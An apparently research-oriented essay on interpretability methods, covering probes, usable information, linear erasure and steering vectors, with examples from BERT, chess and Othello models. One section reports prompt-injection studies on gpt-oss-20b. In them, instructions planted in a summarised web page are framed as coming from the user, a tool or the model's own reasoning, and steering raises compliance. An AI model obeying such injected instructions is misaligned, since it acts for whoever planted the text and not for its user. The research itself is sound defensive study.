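Here *T* is the label, *R* is the activation and *H* is entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. A probe's average loss on new data is never below *H*(*T* | *R*), so subtracting that loss from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the information *R* carries about *T*. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this definition researchers should always use the best probe they can train.

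If every input produces different activations, the true amount of information they contain about the label doesn't depend on the model, because it equals the amount in the text. Processing the text can't add information, so the activations contain at most as much as the text does. Someone with unlimited computing power could also reconstruct the text from the activations, so they contain at least as much.

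Chat tags determine every role, so an ideal probe that read the last token's activation could recover all the roles from any layer, even in a model with random weights, unless two different prompts happened to produce the same activation. A more flexible probe rules out more possible encodings when it fails, but its success reveals less about the model.

Baldwin ran into a mild form of this problem with linear probes for a four-class identity label. Baldwin generated Othello games by four types of player, each of which preferred moves near one corner 80% of the time, and trained a new model on them. A linear probe identified the type with up to 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on a model that had never trained on these players, because the position of the discs reveals the type. Only the six-point difference is evidence that the new model represents player type separately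 from disc positions.

Real probes extract less information than an ideal probe would. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which represent words without their context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText vectors do. Yet in Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, and BERT had the better estimate in only five of eleven languages. Some information was evidently harder for the probes to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of this "ease of extraction".

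Tests that alter activations have the same problem if the mapping from activations to variables is unrestricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, a method that matches a network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm. The researcher uses the mapping to change a variable's value in the network, then checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some nonlinear mapping matches the two. In their experiments, nonlinear mappings made language models with random weights agree with an algorithm for a grammatical task 100% of the time, though such models can't do the task.

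The mapping needed to reach perfect agreement became simpler as training progressed, so its complexity contains information about the model. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy once they no longer required the mapping to be linear.

### Usable information

A researcher can make the question answerable by naming the set of probes in advance. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. The messages contain full information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader can't use it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family *V* of allowed predictors:

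*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The last term is the lowest average loss any member of *V* can reach when predicting *Y* from *X*. *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest average loss any member can reach without *X* as input. Members of *V* must be able to ignore *X*, so the difference is never negative. If *V* contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

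In the XOR example, the label has one bit of entropy. The best linear probe predicts 50% for every input, so its loss is also one bit, and the activations contain zero bits of usable information for linear probes. They contain one bit for a probe family that includes the product *x*₁*x*₂.

Processing data can increase its usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to how a classifier learns more easily from embeddings than from raw word sequences. The definition of usable information also makes precise Alain and Bengio's point that information becomes easier to use in deeper layers.

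Subtracting a probe's average held-out loss from the entropy of the labels gives a lower bound on the information its family of probes can extract. Five equally common roles have an entropy of 2.32 bits. If a softmax probe's average loss on a large held-out set is 1.90 bits, softmax probes can extract at least about 0.42 bits. If a neural network's loss is 0.95 bits, that larger family can extract at least about 1.37 bits. Reporting both figures lets readers see how much the extra flexibility contributed.

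An upper bound is harder because a better probe in the same family may exist. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2*δ*, the true usable information differs from the value fitted on *N* examples by no more than

4ℜ + 2*B*√(2 log(1/*δ*) / *N*)

where *B* limits how extreme the log-probabilities can be and ℜ measures how well the family can fit random noise. With *B* = 5, *N* = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.39 bits, a large margin when the maximum is 2.32. For a flexible family, ℜ can be so large that the bound excludes nothing. Strong negative claims are therefore only realistic for restricted families and large data sets.

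The choice of probe family still needs a reason. Linear probes are a natural choice because the next layer can extract the same information in one step. A network about as large as the model's own MLP would suit a claim about what a layer can compute from the activation. If both fail with adequate data, the activation may still encode the label in another form, but the result limits what those two kinds of probe can recover.

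## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass every test described so far and still read a label that the model doesn't use, because later layers may not read the direction the probe found. To look for evidence of use, researchers can check whether probe scores predict behaviour, erase the label from the activations, or change the label in the activations and observe how the model behaves.

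### Predicting behaviour from the score

Ye and colleagues tested whether their user-role score predicts when gpt-oss-20b obeys an instruction it should ignore. The model had to summarise a web page containing an instruction that the user hadn't given. They put the same instruction in 212 different frames, many of which declared that it came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Across 1,000 trials, they averaged the user score over the tokens of the instruction, leaving out the frame. The model complied in 2% of the trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

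Frames that declare a user might be more persuasive regardless of the score, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression with both the score and the declared role. The baseline role is the assistant.

| Predictor of compliance | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| User score (0 to 1) | 6.01 | 1.30 |
| Declared role: user | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Declared role: tool | −0.64 | 0.32 |

Raising the user score by 0.1 multiplies the odds of compliance by *e*^0.601, or about 1.8, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.4. For frames that declare a user, the fitted probability of compliance rises from 33% at a score of 0.1 to 62% at 0.3. The standard errors are clustered by frame to allow for dependence between trials with the same frame.

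This is strong evidence that the score contains information about compliance beyond the declared role. The evidence is still correlational, because the researchers varied the frames and not the score. A frame might raise the user score and make the instruction stand out from the rest of the page as a separate effect. The score would then predict compliance even if changing it alone had no effect.

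charlescye defended the causal reading in a reply to Mogford, who replicated parts of the study in 2026. The defence compares the frames to instrumental variables, a method economists use when they can't control a cause directly. Any third factor behind both the score and compliance would have to vary with the real tags when the text is constant, respond to declared roles and influence compliance. charlescye argues that such a factor would be the role itself or a component of it. This is a good argument against a single common cause, but it doesn't exclude frames with two separate effects. An instrumental-variable argument requires the frames to affect compliance only through the perceived role, which these data can't establish.

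The evidence is weaker for text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Over 626 attempts, compliance rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. Half of the texts were rewrites in plainer language, so style and score varied together. Mogford found that the score stopped predicting compliance once style was held constant. charlescye attributes this to the scores varying too little within one style.

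### Erasing the label

If a model uses a label, erasing it should change the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to the last layer of BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until a newly trained classifier was within one point of always guessing the most frequent class. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations. Its accuracy before removal was 94% because it could see the words in this test.

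| Label (number of classes) | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech (45) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Entity type (19) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
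| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase (2) | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In Elazar and colleagues' study of BERT, a probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most frequent class, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. They suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. They also found almost no correlation between a label's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, though with only six labels they could have missed a substantial correlation.

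The first row shows the method's main weakness. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions are removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the labels and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them.

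### How many directions a label needs

Researchers can remove far fewer directions if they choose them by comparing class averages. *LEACE* (2023) calls activations linearly guarded if no linear predictor that uses them can achieve a lower loss than a predictor that ignores them, under any convex loss. Equal class averages guarantee this because, with a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all classes share the same average, the probe can do no better than giving every example the same prediction.

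Erasing a label therefore means removing the directions along which the class averages differ. Two averages define a line and three define a plane, so *K* averages differ along at most *K* − 1 directions. Erasing five roles means removing up to four directions, and erasing 30 personas means removing up to 29. Removing only the direction between the user and tool averages would leave the other roles decodable.

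Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tried two methods based on this idea. One removes a direction for each class average, and the other, LEACE, also keeps the overall change to the activations as small as possible. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.8% when LEACE removed grammatical relations, to 71.0% for detailed parts of speech and to 90.2% for coarse ones. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%. When the researchers supplied the correct labels as extra input and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered to about 97%. So BERT uses these labels to predict words, but much less than the 2020 figures suggested.

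### Training a new probe after the removal

Many studies remove only the direction that their probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang tested whether this erases the label. The models were small networks of five kinds, including a four-layer transformer, trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (two classes), the order of three items after repeated rearrangement (six classes), and the depth of nested brackets (eleven classes).

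After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's. New probes also recovered the label after Jiang removed the whole (*K* − 1)-dimensional space spanned by the first probe's weights.

This is consistent with the *K* − 1 rule, because a probe's weights don't have to point along the differences between class averages. Jiang gives the example of an activation (*y*, *y*) that stores a two-class label twice. If the probe uses only the first entry, removing that direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second entry. The class averages differ along the diagonal (1, 1), and removing that one direction would erase both copies.

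The example also shows why removing one probe direction can't test whether the model needs the label. If later layers read the first entry, behaviour collapses even though the label is still available, and if they read the second, behaviour stays the same even though the model uses the label. A drop much larger than the random control's is still evidence that the model relies on something along that direction, but we can conclude almost nothing from the absence of a drop.

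Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had. The table gives the results for the transformer. A loss of 100% means the model's accuracy fell to chance.

| Task | Loss, 32 probe directions | Loss, 32 random directions | Loss, about 100 probe directions | Loss, about 100 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 52% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Rearranging items | 49% | 0% | 97% | 4% |
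| Bracket depth | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |

On the first two tasks, removing a single direction reduced performance by no more than 4.9% in any of the networks, so a researcher who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the networks didn't use the label. For bracket depth, removing 32 directions gives a fairer comparison than removing 100, because removing 100 of the layer's 128 directions is destructive in itself.

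In one training run of Mamba, which isn't a transformer, Jiang removed 23 directions. The new probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the network still solved the odd-or-even task, possibly using a nonlinear code. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors in general may still recover a label after linear erasure. A null result from linear erasure therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the label.

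### Adding or swapping a role

Steering changes the label instead of erasing it. If *μ*ᵤ and *μ*ₜ are the average activations for user and tool messages, the researcher adds

α(*μ*ᵤ − *μ*ₜ)

to the activations of a tool message and lets the model continue. With α = 1, the average tool activation moves to the user average. A random vector of the same length shows how much any change of that size affects behaviour.

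Mogford steered gpt-oss-20b along the probe's reasoning direction on 16 requests, and compliance hardly changed. As a positive control, Mogford also steered along the difference between attempts that had succeeded and attempts the model had refused. Pushing refused attempts towards compliance changed the success rate from 25% to 19%, and pushing successful ones towards refusal changed it from 75% to 62%. The method couldn't change behaviour even along a direction designed to do so, so the first null result is uninformative about the role-confusion theory.

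Mogford then tried activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with activations from another. Replacing the imitated reasoning's activations with those from its plainer version reduced compliance from 75% to 25%. But a random change of equal size reduced it just as much, so the effect couldn't be attributed to the role.

A 2026 follow-up experiment on the same model was more successful. The researchers placed one instruction after a declaration that it came from the user and after a declaration that it came from a tool. They averaged the activations on the instruction's tokens at layer 11 for each version and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. Adding it to the tool version raised compliance from nearly 0% to nearly 80% at the highest strength, with 50 trials at each strength. Subtracting it from the user version reduced compliance to nearly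 0%. Random vectors, with 20 trials at each strength, had less effect.

This is better causal evidence than the regression, since the text stayed the same while the activations changed. But the vector contains every average difference that the declarations produced, including any unrelated to role. The declarations already affected compliance, so adding their difference may just reproduce that effect. To test the role probe, I would split the vector into the part within the four-dimensional space the probe reads and the part outside it, then steer with each, scaled to the same length.

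The researchers also reported that steering moved the role probe's scores at layer 14 to nearly 1. This is a useful check that the vector reached that layer, but it isn't evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a linear probe's output changes almost by construction when a researcher alters its input. Even a change in the output of a probe at a later layer shows only that the information spreads through the network, so a test of use has to measure the model's behaviour.

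### Why random vectors are a weak comparison

Comparing the role direction with random directions can rule out the possibility that any change of the same size would have the same effect, but another meaningful direction might work as well. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies a chess transformer and probes for pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. Changing activations along the pin direction altered the model's evaluation of the position. A change of the same size along a placebo direction had a larger effect, though the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The placebo represented a broader concept, the alignment of a king with an enemy piece that attacks along lines. The model's recommended move rarely changed. For roles, a suitable placebo might be the direction that separates formal from informal text.

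Different vectors can also have the same effect. If adding a vector *v*₀ doesn't change the output, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ steer the model identically, so a successful steering vector need not be the direction the model normally uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different vectors have the same effect, using five traits in two models. Adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to the measured traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 also gave similar results, though this may mean only that neither vector did much.

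A perfectly decodable label can also fail to steer behaviour. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), whose turn it was in a board game remained perfectly decodable from a language model's activations. The researchers took the average difference in activations between positions with X to move and positions with O to move, and added it to the model's activations at six layers. In the middle layers, this direction did not drive the choice of move by itself.

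### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

The layer sweeps suggested that probe accuracy may peak well after the model has computed a label. Interventions can work best at yet another depth. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer on chess moves. For each square, a linear probe predicted one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six piece types in either colour).

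To remove a piece from the model's internal board, the researchers subtracted the probe's weight vector for that piece and square from the activations. The average probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without the piece rose from 41% to 89%. The model's preferred move stayed the same only 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length, so the probe's directions do affect behaviour here.

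Probe accuracy peaked at 95% around layers 7 and 8 and was still 94% at layer 12. Interventions worked best at layers 3 to 7 and were less effective at later layers. Davis and colleagues explain that very early interventions come before the model has encoded the board, while late ones come after it has used that information.

*Refit the Probe* found a similar gap in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the bracket task. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, the last layer, but removing its direction reduced performance most at layer 7. The drop there was 30 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction, though it varied widely between training runs. Because the test removed only one direction, it shows where the model is sensitive to that direction but doesn't establish where the model depends on the label. In either model, a researcher who intervenes only at the layer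 with the most accurate probe could miss an effect.

### Redundancy and unnatural activations

A model may use a label even if erasing it from some tokens has no effect, because other tokens can contain copies. If a researcher erases the role from a message's tokens at layer 10, the tag tokens still contain it, and attention at layer 11 can copy it back. Steering can also fail because the model may use the unchanged copy. To rule this out, the researcher has to intervene on both the tags and the message, and at all later layers. The random control then has to change the same number of directions at the same tokens and layers, since a larger intervention is more likely to disrupt the model in other ways.

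Steering with activations that never occur on real text can produce effects unrelated to how the model normally works. Suppose the role shifts activations by 1 unit in either direction, and a neuron in a later MLP responds only above 5. Real text never triggers this neuron, but steering by 10 units does, and the model's behaviour then changes through a pathway it never uses for roles. *Refit the Probe* describes a related finding by Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which an intervention appeared to change a feature but worked through a normally dormant pathway.

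Unnatural activations can also suppress behaviour by disrupting the model, as Mogford's random changes did. In the chess study, small steering vectors had little effect and very large ones produced nonsense, so Davis and colleagues used a vector half as long as the normalised activation. For role steering, the distance between the two class averages gives a natural scale. An effect near α = 1 is much more relevant to ordinary conversations than one that appears only at α = 10.
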